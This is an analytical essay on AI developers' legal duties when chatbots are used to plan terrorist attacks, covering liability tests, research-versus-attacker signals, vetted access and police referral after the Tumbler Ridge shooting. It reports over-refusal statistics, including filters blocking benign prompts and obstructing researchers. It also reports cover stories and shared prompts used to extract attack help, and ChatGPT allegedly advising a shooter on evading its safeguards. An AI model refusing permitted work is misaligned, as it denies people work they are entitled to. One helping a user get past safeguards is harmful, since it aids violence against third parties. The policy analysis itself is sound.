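A strict rule might stop a chatbot from helping an attacker without preventing the attack. An attacker whose request is refused can use a search engine, a chatbot with weaker safeguards or an open-weight model modified not to refuse. Most lawful users keep using the same chatbot and have more of their requests refused.

Attackers have plenty of alternatives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Users with no violent plans may also switch. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may turn to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and points to the popularity of companion apps that allow sexual roleplay.

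Displacement lowers the number of attacks prevented, which can change the result of Hand's test. Suppose the $30 million safeguard would prevent one attack every two years if attackers had no alternative tools. If half of them switched tools and succeeded anyway, it would prevent one every four years. The losses avoided would still cover the $30 million, but not the $50 million total if each of the 20 million wrongful refusals also cost a user a dollar.

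Displacement is unlikely to be complete, however. The soldier in Las Vegas and, reportedly, the boy in Pirkkala used ChatGPT even though other tools existed. Finding and running an altered model takes some effort, and a person who is undecided or easily discouraged may not bother, though an organised group probably would. The objection is therefore stronger against rules aimed at experienced terrorists than against rules aimed at lone beginners.

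How far a duty would push attackers to other models also depends on what it covers and requires. If a law applied to every hosted chatbot, an attacker would gain less by moving from one company to another, although open-weight models would remain available. Testing doesn't push anyone elsewhere, because it doesn't involve refusing users' requests. Heath wants developers to run regular red-teaming exercises on terrorism with outside experts, and to share what they learn with governments and other companies. Lawful users would be worse off only if a developer responded to the results by refusing more of their questions.

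### Why reasonable care might not be enough

Under Hand's formula, reasonable care already rises with the size of the loss. If a safeguard would prevent one attack every ten years, a developer should spend up to $14.2 million a year on it when each attack would kill ten people, and up to $142 million when each would kill a hundred. Supporters of heightened responsibility therefore can't count the number of deaths again to justify a stricter duty. They need to show why negligence law would fail to produce the care it requires.

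One possible reason is that developers test their models in private. A victim's family may not know what the company tested, what it found or which safeguard it rejected as too expensive. Voluntary publication hasn't solved this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A low score doesn't prove that a company's model is unsafe, since the researchers assessed what the policies committed it to do, but outsiders can't hold a company to commitments that its policy leaves out.

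Competition is another reason. A developer pays for its safeguards immediately and may lose customers who dislike refusals or monitoring, as Anthropic found when it required business customers to let it keep their data. The benefits go mostly to strangers who will never know they were at risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments that interfere with growth, and cites a finding that large AI companies had followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. A rule that binds every competitor reduces the competitive disadvantage of having safeguards.

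Court rulings may also be too unpredictable to guide developers. AI Frontiers argues that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways, and that nobody agrees on which standard to apply. A statute could tell developers in advance what to do. But the same article points out that state governments may lack the expertise to enforce such laws and that qualified independent auditors are scarce. Those shortages would also weaken mandatory testing.

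Weil's objection would apply even if courts had perfect information. Suppose the $30 million safeguard would prevent only one attack every ten years. The expected loss it avoids is $14.2 million a year, so under Hand's test the developer can leave it out, and the victims of the attacks it would have prevented get nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would still save money by leaving it out. But if courts awarded damages equal to the official figure, the developer would pay those victims about $14.2 million a year on average, and would have to consider that cost when deciding how widely to offer the model and in what form. According to Weil, courts applying Hand's test rarely ask whether a defendant should have chosen a less dangerous kind of activity. For an AI developer, that choice could include whether to publish a model's weights.

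These reasons support different duties:

| Problem with ordinary care | Duty that would address it |
|---|---|
| Victims can't see the company's tests | Publication, or access for independent testers |
| Careful companies lose customers | A minimum standard for all competitors |
| A company can't pay large damages | Compulsory insurance |
| Victims bear risks that were reasonable to take | Strict liability |

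All of these problems also arise with other harms. Companies test for suicide risk in private too, and competition also discourages them from spending to prevent fraud. Some officials who want stricter rules have proposed ones that cover more than attack planning. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reported that Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in criminal activity. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that a bipartisan group of US senators wants civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks and other harms.

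The fourth premise therefore supports some stricter duties fairly strongly, particularly the duty to publish, but it doesn't justify limiting them to attacks. Only the first premise could justify that limit, and the best argument for that premise applies to violence against third parties in general.

### A library, a chemical seller, a gun maker and a consultant

People's views about what AI developers owe often depend on which older supplier they compare them to. Few people would blame a librarian who lent a chemistry textbook to someone who later built a bomb, and most would dislike a rule that made librarians question readers about their motives. A chatbot that explains how explosives work is doing much the same thing as that librarian. The comparison fails when the user keeps asking, because a chatbot, unlike a textbook, can adapt its answer to a particular building, budget and deadline.

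Sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives have much stricter duties. The European Commission says terrorists used homemade explosives in attacks including those in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars the public from obtaining the most dangerous of these chemicals, though a country may license some of them at limited strengths. Before selling them to a business, the seller must check the buyer's identity and trade and ask about the intended use. For a wider list of chemicals, sellers must have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and must report them within 24 hours of judging them suspicious. One warning sign is a customer who can't plausibly explain what the chemicals are for.

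The EU's rule for chemical sellers is the best precedent for heightened responsibility. It requires sellers to watch for signs of an attack, even though most customers are legitimate and the seller isn't an accomplice, and it applies whatever the buyer's ideology. But the rule covers a short list of substances, and no similar list exists for questions to a chatbot. Months of private conversation also reveal far more about someone than a purchase record does. And because the rule binds every seller in the EU, a refused buyer can't lawfully get the same chemical from another seller there, while a refused chatbot user may find an open-weight model in minutes.

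American gun makers are at the other extreme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) explains that a 2005 law generally bars suits against them when someone else uses a gun to commit a crime. Victims can still sue if a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. They can also sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit in which Mexico accused a manufacturer and a distributor of helping traffickers arm its drug cartels, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting.

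Gun makers' immunity doesn't show that suppliers of dangerous products normally owe nothing. Congress had to pass a statute to create the immunity, after cities and victims had filed many suits, and it did so partly to protect access to guns and a constitutional right. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found the law increased handgun production and sales. That fits Weil's point that liability affects both how much of a risky activity companies do and how carefully they do it.

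A company running a chatbot can see every message, and users sometimes state their purpose, whereas a gun maker usually has no contact with the person who fires the gun. The developer of an open-weight model is much more like the gun maker, because it cannot see how people use the model once it has published the weights. But before release, it can decide how well the model's refusals will withstand tampering.

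The least flattering comparison is to a hired consultant. A security consultant who knowingly spent three weeks helping a client choose the place and time for a massacre would be an accomplice. A chatbot that compares options, remembers earlier answers and suggests the next step is much more like a consultant than a book. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that product liability fits an AI system that works as a bounded instrument, but that courts should examine the interaction itself when harm arises from sustained planning between a person and an AI system.

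But a consultant understands what his client wants and can go to prison for helping. The developer's employees may never have read any of the conversation, so the company may lack the knowledge that makes the consultant guilty. The comparison gives the developer a reason to design a chatbot that stops helping when a user reveals a violent purpose, but it doesn't show that the company is an accomplice whenever that design fails.

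The best comparison for a chatbot depends on how it is used. It resembles a library when it answers a general question, a chemical seller when the request concerns dangerous materials, and a consultant when it works on someone's plan for weeks. A duty based on these comparisons would become stricter as the help became more specific and the user's purpose clearer. A single rule for every question that mentions violence would treat someone asking a general question the same as someone getting weeks of help with a plan.

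### Whether the attacker alone is responsible

One moral objection to the whole argument is that the attacker, not the developer, chose to kill people. Congress gave this reason for protecting gun makers, objecting to suits that blamed an industry for harm "solely caused by others". If a company trained its model to refuse and the attacker lied to get around the refusal, the company can fairly say that he wronged it too. Some people also worry that blaming a chatbot gives a murderer an excuse.

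Supporters of a stricter duty can reply that one person's guilt doesn't have to reduce another's. Dianne Feinstein, a senator who opposed the gun law, said that companies generally "may be liable for their negligence, even if others are liable as well". If a chemical seller ignores a customer's obvious warning signs, the bomber is still fully guilty of murder, and the seller is guilty of something much less serious. A court can punish the bomber as severely as if he had acted without help.

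Hand's barge case shows how a court can divide a loss among several parties. The barge broke loose because a tug's crew had handled its mooring lines carelessly. Hand still made the barge's owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking, because the owner's attendant should have been there to call for help. The tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug were responsible for a third each. The parallel with an attack is imperfect, since everyone in that case was careless and no one intended harm. A deliberate murder seems to break the connection between an earlier mistake and the death in a way that another careless act doesn't.

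*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer with weak safety standards should not escape liability by blaming a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. It would allow that defence only when the user's methods were sophisticated. Government investigators got attack plans from four major chatbots using methods they described as common, so those methods might not excuse a developer under this standard. The requirement makes moral sense because a safeguard that fails against common tricks gives little protection against the people it was built to stop.

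Shared responsibility still requires the developer to have done something wrong. If it took every precaution worth taking and a determined user got past them all, it's hard to say that the developer shares the blame. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, so its supporters need another justification, such as that a company earning money from a risky product is better placed to bear the loss than the family of a victim who never used it.

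## Telling counter-terrorism research from attack planning

A developer that wants to refuse attackers has to tell them apart from people who study or prevent attacks, who ask many of the same questions. Counter-terrorism analysts want to know why one plot succeeded and another failed. Venue-security staff look for weak points in their own buildings. Journalists reconstruct how a killer prepared, content moderators check whether a manual is dangerous, and novelists and students try to understand how an attacker thinks.

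Researchers who test chatbots write exactly what they think an attacker would write. During the tests in GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), some platforms refused government investigators' requests or suspended their accounts. The companies were right to do so, judging by what they could see.

### Four requests that could come from either side

A dual-use request is one that a legitimate user and an attacker could make in the same words. The table gives four examples.

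| Request | Professional | Attacker | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a named venue is busiest | A security manager deciding where to post staff | Someone choosing a time | Proof that the person works for the venue |
| Why police stopped a past plot | An analyst or student comparing failed plots | Someone who wants to avoid the same mistakes | Whether the user moves on from the old case to his own circumstances |
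| Whether the instructions in an extremist manual would work | A moderator deciding how urgently to remove it | Someone deciding whether to rely on it | Whether the user also wants the errors corrected |
| How a man could hide his preparations from his family | A novelist writing the character | Someone who lives with his family | Whether the user needs a believable scene or a method that works |

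The security manager needs a precise answer, so the developer has to know who is asking. News reports and court records usually already contain the answer to the question about the failed plot, so a model can answer that question for everyone and become more careful if the user starts asking how to improve on the plot.

In the manual and novel cases, the developer can often avoid judging the user by choosing an answer that helps the professional and gives an attacker little. A moderator needs to know that a manual is dangerous, but doesn't need to know how to correct its errors. A novelist needs a scene that readers will believe, which doesn't require working instructions. This approach fails only for the smaller number of people, such as forensic chemists and bomb-disposal instructors, whose work depends on the dangerous detail.

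### What happens when a user claims to be a researcher

Tech Against Terrorism measured how much a user's stated purpose affects a model's answer by giving models the same technical requests with different reasons attached. Models complied 17% of the time when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user said the request was for research.

Both averages include the two models whose refusals had been removed, which complied with nearly everything. If every model received the same number of questions, and those two complied equally often whatever reason the user gave, then the other 25 complied about 11% of the time when the user claimed to be an attacker and 38% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. On those assumptions, changing the stated reason, which any user can do, more than tripled their compliance rate.

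Many models therefore rely heavily on what users say about themselves. A researcher should sometimes get an answer, though, so the result doesn't show that models should ignore a stated purpose. If the question is why a past plot failed, a developer should want its model to answer a student and refuse someone who has just said he is planning an attack. If the question is how to make a weapon, the model should almost never answer either person, since it can't check the claim and a real specialist has other sources. The benchmark drew its requests from real terrorist uses, so many of them probably deserved a refusal whatever the user said, but the averages don't show how many.

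They also don't show whether claiming a research purpose made models comply more or declaring a harmful one made them comply less. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) compared the 42% with the 32% of all responses that gave usable help, which makes the effect look smaller. But the 32% covers every stated purpose and measures how useful the answers were, so it isn't a baseline for compliance.

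The 17% is harder to defend than the 42%, because a user who says he wants to hurt people has given the model direct evidence of his intent, which it usually lacks.

### What each signal catches and whom it wrongly stops

A developer has five main signals for telling researchers from attackers: the user's stated purpose, their verified identity or employer, whether they name a target and date, how much practical detail they want, and how the conversation develops.

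Screening requests by their stated purpose catches only attackers who are candid or careless, and it wrongly stops honest people who don't think to explain themselves, such as a security guard who types a bare question. A stated purpose is also the easiest signal to fake, and once one person finds a cover story that works, others can copy it. DW quotes two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, who saw extremists' supporters "sharing AI prompts and conversation links" and working out together how to get the answers they wanted.

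Verifying a user's identity or employer deters attackers who want to stay anonymous, and it gives investigators a name if an attacker goes ahead. But it also wrongly blocks freelance journalists, novelists, self-funded scholars and anyone whose employer the developer doesn't recognise. Faking an employer takes more effort than claiming one in a prompt, but an attacker can borrow someone's account. The Moonshot researchers also saw extremists' supporters splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Some attackers have respectable jobs, like the soldier in Las Vegas, who would probably have passed an employer check.

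A named target and a date make a request look much more like a plan, but a steward preparing for Saturday's match would mention both too, because nobody can protect a venue without discussing it. An attacker can avoid naming the target by asking about a type of building and applying the answer himself. He may not even need a target in mind, since the platforms in GAO's tests suggested specific locations. A filter that reads only users' requests could therefore miss the target, so the developer would have to check the model's answers too.

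The level of practical detail a user asks for is harder to disguise, because someone who needs instructions must eventually ask for them, though they can spread the request over several questions. Checking for this catches people trying to make a weapon they don't understand, but misses attacks that need no instructions, such as the stabbings in Southport and Pirkkala. The people it wrongly stops are mostly specialists, who can often use professional sources instead.

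The course of a conversation can reveal a purpose that no single message does. According to ASIS International, an association of security managers, the boy in Pirkkala spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan. Few people spend months developing both a manifesto and a workable plan, though a student might analyse a manifesto and a novelist might write one for a character. Most of the chatbots in the CCDH test missed this signal. OpenAI called that study's methods "flawed and misleading", according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

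An attacker can break up the pattern by opening a new conversation or using several chatbots. The signal also wrongly flags people who work with violent material, such as content moderators, whose chat history would look alarming after a normal working day. Persistence after a refusal is ambiguous too, because GAO's investigators kept trying as an attacker would, and a historian does the same when a filter has blocked an ordinary question.

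### A hypothetical example with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should change a developer's opinion of a user. It is the share of researchers who show the signal divided by the share of attackers who show it:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 1,000 researchers ask a certain question for every attacker who asks it. Before the developer knows anything else, the odds that a user asking it is a researcher are 1,000 to 1.

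| Signal | Researchers who show it | Attackers who show it | Likelihood ratio | New odds of being a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a research purpose | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 1,056 to 1 |
| Has a verified affiliation | 60% | 1% | 60 | 60,000 to 1 |
| Has no verified affiliation | 40% | 99% | 0.40 | 404 to 1 |

A user's claim to be doing research is almost worthless as evidence, because attackers make it nearly as often as researchers do. A verified affiliation is very strong evidence that the user is a researcher, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the user is an attacker. A user without one is still 404 times more likely to be a researcher than an attacker.

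If the developer answered only affiliated users, it would turn away 400 of the 1,000 researchers and have a 99% chance of turning away the one attacker. Nearly all the harm from the rule would fall on independent researchers. That might be justified when the answer could help someone make a chemical weapon, but it would make no sense for a question about why police caught a gang ten years ago.

The ratio of 60 would probably fall once attackers had a reason to acquire affiliations. If 10% of them could steal, borrow or honestly hold one, it would drop to 6. A developer can't multiply the ratios for different signals, because the signals overlap. Nearly everyone with a university post would also claim a research purpose, so the claim adds almost no information once the developer has checked the post.

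Some details in a request make it more likely that the sender is planning an attack. Suppose 2% of researchers and 40% of attackers name a real place and a date. The likelihood ratio is 0.05, so naming both lowers the odds that the sender is a researcher from 1,000:1 to 50:1. Even then, 50 of every 51 people who send such a request are harmless. The developer has good reason to give a narrower answer or ask what the user is working on, but much less reason to treat them as a suspect.

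### Section 58 and the arrest of Rizwaan Sabir

Britain faced this problem long before chatbots. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019, viewing such information online has also been a crime. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person meant to help anyone carry out an attack, and the maximum sentence is 15 years.

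The law protects researchers through a defence of reasonable excuse. Amendments in 2019 state that the defence covers journalism and academic research. It also covers people who didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained information of this kind. The list is not exhaustive, so a novelist or a moderator could also claim a reasonable excuse, though with less certainty than an academic.

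Section 57, a related offence, depends more on intent. The Court of Appeal found that possessing material was not enough; the person had to intend to use it for terrorism, as Glanville explained in an article for the free-speech group Index on Censorship. She complained that this kind of terrorism prevention leaves no room for intellectual curiosity or serious research. The 2019 amendments answered part of that complaint by protecting journalists and academics, a change that Index on Censorship described as much lobbied for. It also noted that the same legislation widened the range of offences.

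A defence in court may come too late to help a researcher. In May 2008 police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham who studied Islamist extremism. He had downloaded a 1,500-page version of an al-Qaeda training manual while preparing for a PhD, and had sent it to a clerical worker who had access to a printer. The university found the file on the worker's computer and called the police. Newman (2008) reports in *Nottingham scholar held for 6 days under anti-terror law* that police held both men for six days before releasing them without charge. The document was freely available online, and Amazon was selling an al-Qaeda training manual for $14.95.

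Sabir had the credentials that a developer might now ask for, and they should have helped to clear him. He was enrolled at a university and had a research proposal, and his lecturers knew what he was studying. But nobody spoke to him or his tutors before sending in the police, according to an academic quoted in Dawn's *Student researching on Al Qaeda detained in Britain*. She was convinced that his Muslim faith had played a part. Statewatch's *Papers please* reports that the grounds for suspicion also included two journal articles relevant to his research and activities linked to support for Palestinian rights.

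The clerical worker would have failed an affiliation check. The university said there was "no reasonable rationale" for him to have the manual, because he was neither an academic nor a student. Sabir said the worker had it only because he could print it.

*£20,000 detention* (Peace News, 2011) reported that Nottinghamshire police paid Sabir £20,000 in an out-of-court settlement in 2011. A police standards inquiry later upheld a complaint from Rod Thornton, one of Sabir's lecturers, that officers had "made up" what he told them in an interview, according to *British police fabricate terrorist case against Rizwaan Sabir* (Whelan, 2012). That account was published on a socialist website and was hostile to the police.

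The Southport attacker also had an al-Qaeda manual, so possession alone would not have distinguished a murderer from a student. The law now lists academic research as an excuse, which might make police more careful with someone like Sabir. But they never charged him, so he never reached the stage at which a defendant relies on that excuse. A researcher whose account a developer has banned faces a similar but milder problem. An appeal may restore the account, but only after the ban has interrupted the work.

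### The European exemption for research

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) protects research at an earlier stage, through its definition of terrorist content. Material falls outside the definition if someone shares it with the public for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism. Authorities have to assess the "true purpose" of sharing it, so calling it research is not enough to exempt it. They should also consider the wording, the context and how much harm the material could cause.

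The regulation doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot, but it is useful evidence of what happens when officials have to judge whether a claimed research purpose is real.

*Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, draws on interviews with officials, companies, academics and campaigners about the regulation. The interviewees had little experience of applying the exemption, partly because authorities with limited staff concentrated on obvious propaganda. One official said of educational platforms, "we don't touch them, if we know them". This informal affiliation check favours institutions that officials already recognise.

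Other interviewees described malicious groups that spread terrorist content disguised as journalism or education. One feared that some terrorism scholars were more likely than others to have their work removed because of their names or the language they wrote in. FRA found that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. A developer that trained a filter on past moderation decisions could reproduce that bias.

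Some of the experts also doubted that the underlying definitions suit quick decisions. Lawmakers wrote them for criminal courts, which can hear evidence about what a person intended. Platforms have only an hour to obey a removal order, and a chatbot must answer or refuse within seconds.

### Refusals that researchers meet now

There is little direct evidence about how often AI models refuse people who study extremism. The best recent figures come from research on refusals in general. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave several models 7,664 prompts from public test collections. An input filter on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stopped 794 of them, or 10.4%. Labels from outside the study marked 517 of those 794 prompts as benign.

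The model itself wrote another 790 refusals, so about half of all refusals came from the filter. When the filter refused, the model could not ask what the user was doing or offer a safer answer.

Ordinary users would probably be blocked far less often, because many prompts in such collections were chosen to look dangerous. But people who study extremism routinely ask harmless questions that look dangerous, so they should expect to be blocked more often than most users.

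*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify other models' responses. The provider's content filter also blocked five examples in this study. One involved indiscriminate weapons, one involved violent crime, and three used the same query about abusing a coding tool. The disruption was minor, but it shows that content filters can obstruct research on other safeguards.

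The damage could be worse for a researcher using a model to sort thousands of extremist posts. If the filter blocks the most violent ones, the results will leave out much of what the researcher wanted to study. The researcher could switch to an open-weight model altered not to refuse, and the developer would then have pushed a legitimate user towards the kind of tool it most fears attackers using.

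### Vetted access as it exists now

In cybersecurity, developers have begun to check who their users are instead of guessing their intent from their questions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code may want to repair it or to break into someone else's system. The company acknowledges that restrictions have caused "friction for good-faith work", so it began a pilot programme based on identity and trust, in which security teams can apply for access to more capable or more permissive models. Approved users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies.

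The programme has more than one level of access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The first participants included open-source security teams, vulnerability researchers and large companies. OpenAI later offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for specialised security work, in a limited preview to people who defend critical infrastructure.

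Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. By June 2026 more than 200 companies and governments had access, and Anthropic was planning a formal trusted-access programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 at launch, so the model might refuse some legitimate security work. Vetting was meant to help with this, but organisations had already spent two months lobbying for access, which is easier for large companies than for a lone researcher.

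The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the companies' partner lists would need explicit approval from the US government, although an official described participation as voluntary. If the same arrangement applied to terrorism research, scholars who criticise a government's counter-terrorism policy might need that government's approval to use the best tools.

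Heath's survey of the field mentions limited-access partner programmes only for catastrophic risks, and no comparable programme for counter-terrorism research. Governments haven't filled the gap. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that British and American policies did not require developers to give outside researchers access, and that the EU's AI Act set no minimum conditions for it.

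A counter-terrorism programme could copy parts of the cybersecurity model. A venue's security manager could prove where he works and get detailed answers about that venue only. A moderator's employer could vouch for a whole team and agree to keep records of what its members ask. Students and novelists have no similar credentials, but most of their questions shouldn't need special access if the filter doesn't misclassify history or fiction as attack planning.

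Independent researchers who need sensitive detail are the hardest to accommodate. Instead of requiring an employer, a developer could accept a record of published work or a reference from an established scholar. Checking these would take staff time, and a referee could be fooled. The developer would also have to keep watching approved accounts, since a genuine researcher can sell their login or come to support violence. Approval alone would not settle whether a researcher or developer had legal protection if something went wrong.

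## When a developer should report a user to the police

Vetting helps a developer decide how far to trust users who apply for special access, but most users never apply. Sometimes an employee reads a flagged conversation and thinks the user might kill someone. The developer can ban that user and can also report them to the police. Its referral threshold is the level of apparent danger at which it gives a user's details to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI used a threshold it had set itself to decide whether to report a teenager in British Columbia.

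### What happened before and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days that June, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and employees reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that about a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact them. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for contacting the police required.

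On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before shooting herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It gave that account to the police as well.

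Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa later that month, and O'Leary's letter followed two days after the meeting. She wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that a user no longer had to discuss a target, means and timing before OpenAI would consider a referral. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account it banned in June. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect but got no answer. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 10, it could have rechecked old cases while there was still time to act on this one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

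In a letter to the town in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the review, the ban, the decision not to refer the case to police, and the second account. The parties dispute who decided against a referral and why. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that company leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Other plaintiffs blame the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies their claims (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image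 ahead of safety*).

In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had banned the first account over discussion of an attack on a well-known shopping mall, and that ChatGPT later advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). On October 14, US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with her to plan the attack, according to an Al Jazeera article republished as Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). The charge is unproven, but if it is true, she had help with her plans from a person as well as a chatbot.

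In December a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the chat logs over OpenAI's objections but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The families' complaint, now largely unredacted, quotes Van Rootselaar telling ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she thought about a mass-casualty attack and enjoyed the thought. According to Johnson's *‘Barbie with a body count’* (2026), the complaint also describes an exchange in which she said she had access to firearms, and another in which she wrote that she was going to carry out a shooting at a mall and the chatbot allegedly assured her that it would not call the police. The plaintiffs chose these extracts to support their case, so the full logs may give a different impression of how often she talked this way.

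### The trouble with "credible and imminent"

About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so the shooting may not have been imminent in June 2025. OpenAI's managers could therefore have applied their standard correctly and still not reported a future killer's messages to the police. A standard that requires a threat to be both credible and imminent leaves out someone who is serious but not yet ready to act.

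Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, made this criticism soon after the shooting. She argued in a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM that police should investigate if a company has real concerns about people's safety, "even if it's not imminent".

Requiring imminence limits reports to cases in which people could die while the developer waits for better evidence, and it keeps the police away from people who have said something alarming but may never act. OpenAI kept the word "imminent" in the policy it described in April, but it says it would now refer the June 2025 account to the police, even though that user didn't attack anyone until months later. It must therefore be reading "imminent" more loosely than before, and outsiders can't tell how loosely.

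OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or country and no figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on these cases in early 2027.

Whether a referral would have prevented the shooting is also uncertain. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one phone call could have. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, and police had seized firearms from the household, which the lawful owner later petitioned to get back. In his view, the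 people closest to her already knew a great deal about the danger. But knowing that a troubled teenager lives near guns is different from reading that she enjoys imagining a massacre. Her messages might have changed how the police dealt with those guns, depending on when the police received them.

### The duty to protect in Tarasoff v. Regents

The best-known American precedent for a duty to report comes from psychotherapy, in a case recounted in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined, so they notified the campus police. Officers found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He then murdered her, and her parents sued.

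In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect reasonably identifiable victims. The therapist in that case had told the police, but the patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff, and the duty could require more than telling the police. California has since written the duty into a statute, which lets a therapist satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the intended victim and the police.

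Lior counts 29 US states in which therapists must warn or protect people, 17 in which they may, and four that recognise neither rule.

Lior proposes that courts adapt this duty to AI companies, beginning with cases where a person has reviewed a user's flagged conversations. Depending on the danger, the company might restrict the account, alert the police or call an emergency contact the user had named. A legal advantage of this approach is that a court could ask the familiar question of whether the company acted reasonably once warned, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or whether its design is defective.

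She also thinks the duty would suit AI companies better than therapists. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional duty of confidentiality, while an AI company owes its users much weaker confidentiality, if any. This is one of her less convincing points. People often confide in chatbots as they would in a diary or a friend, so the weak legal protection for those conversations could just as well be a reason to strengthen it.

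### How far a developer resembles a therapist

A therapist has met the patient, usually knows some of his history, and can ask what he meant, while a developer sees text from a stranger who may have given a false age or borrowed someone else's account. Lior concedes that even trained therapists struggle to show that they can predict violence, and content reviewers usually have less training and far less information.

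A developer has some advantages over a therapist. It holds an exact record of what the user wrote, sometimes over many months, while a therapist may have only notes from an hour a week. Users may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from a professional who could have them confined.

The lack of a named victim is a more serious difficulty. Poddar named the woman he meant to kill, so his therapists knew whom to warn. According to the families' complaint, Van Rootselaar discussed a mall and a high-rise building in another province. She instead attacked her own family and a local school. A warning to the places she had mentioned would have gone to the wrong people, so only someone who could assess her, such as the police or a mental-health team, could have made use of one.

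The court's words "should determine" would also mean something different for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A therapist who overlooks obvious signs in one of 40 patients has been careless. Under the same words, the company might have to search every conversation to avoid blame for missing one. Lior's version avoids this by starting with a flag and a human review.

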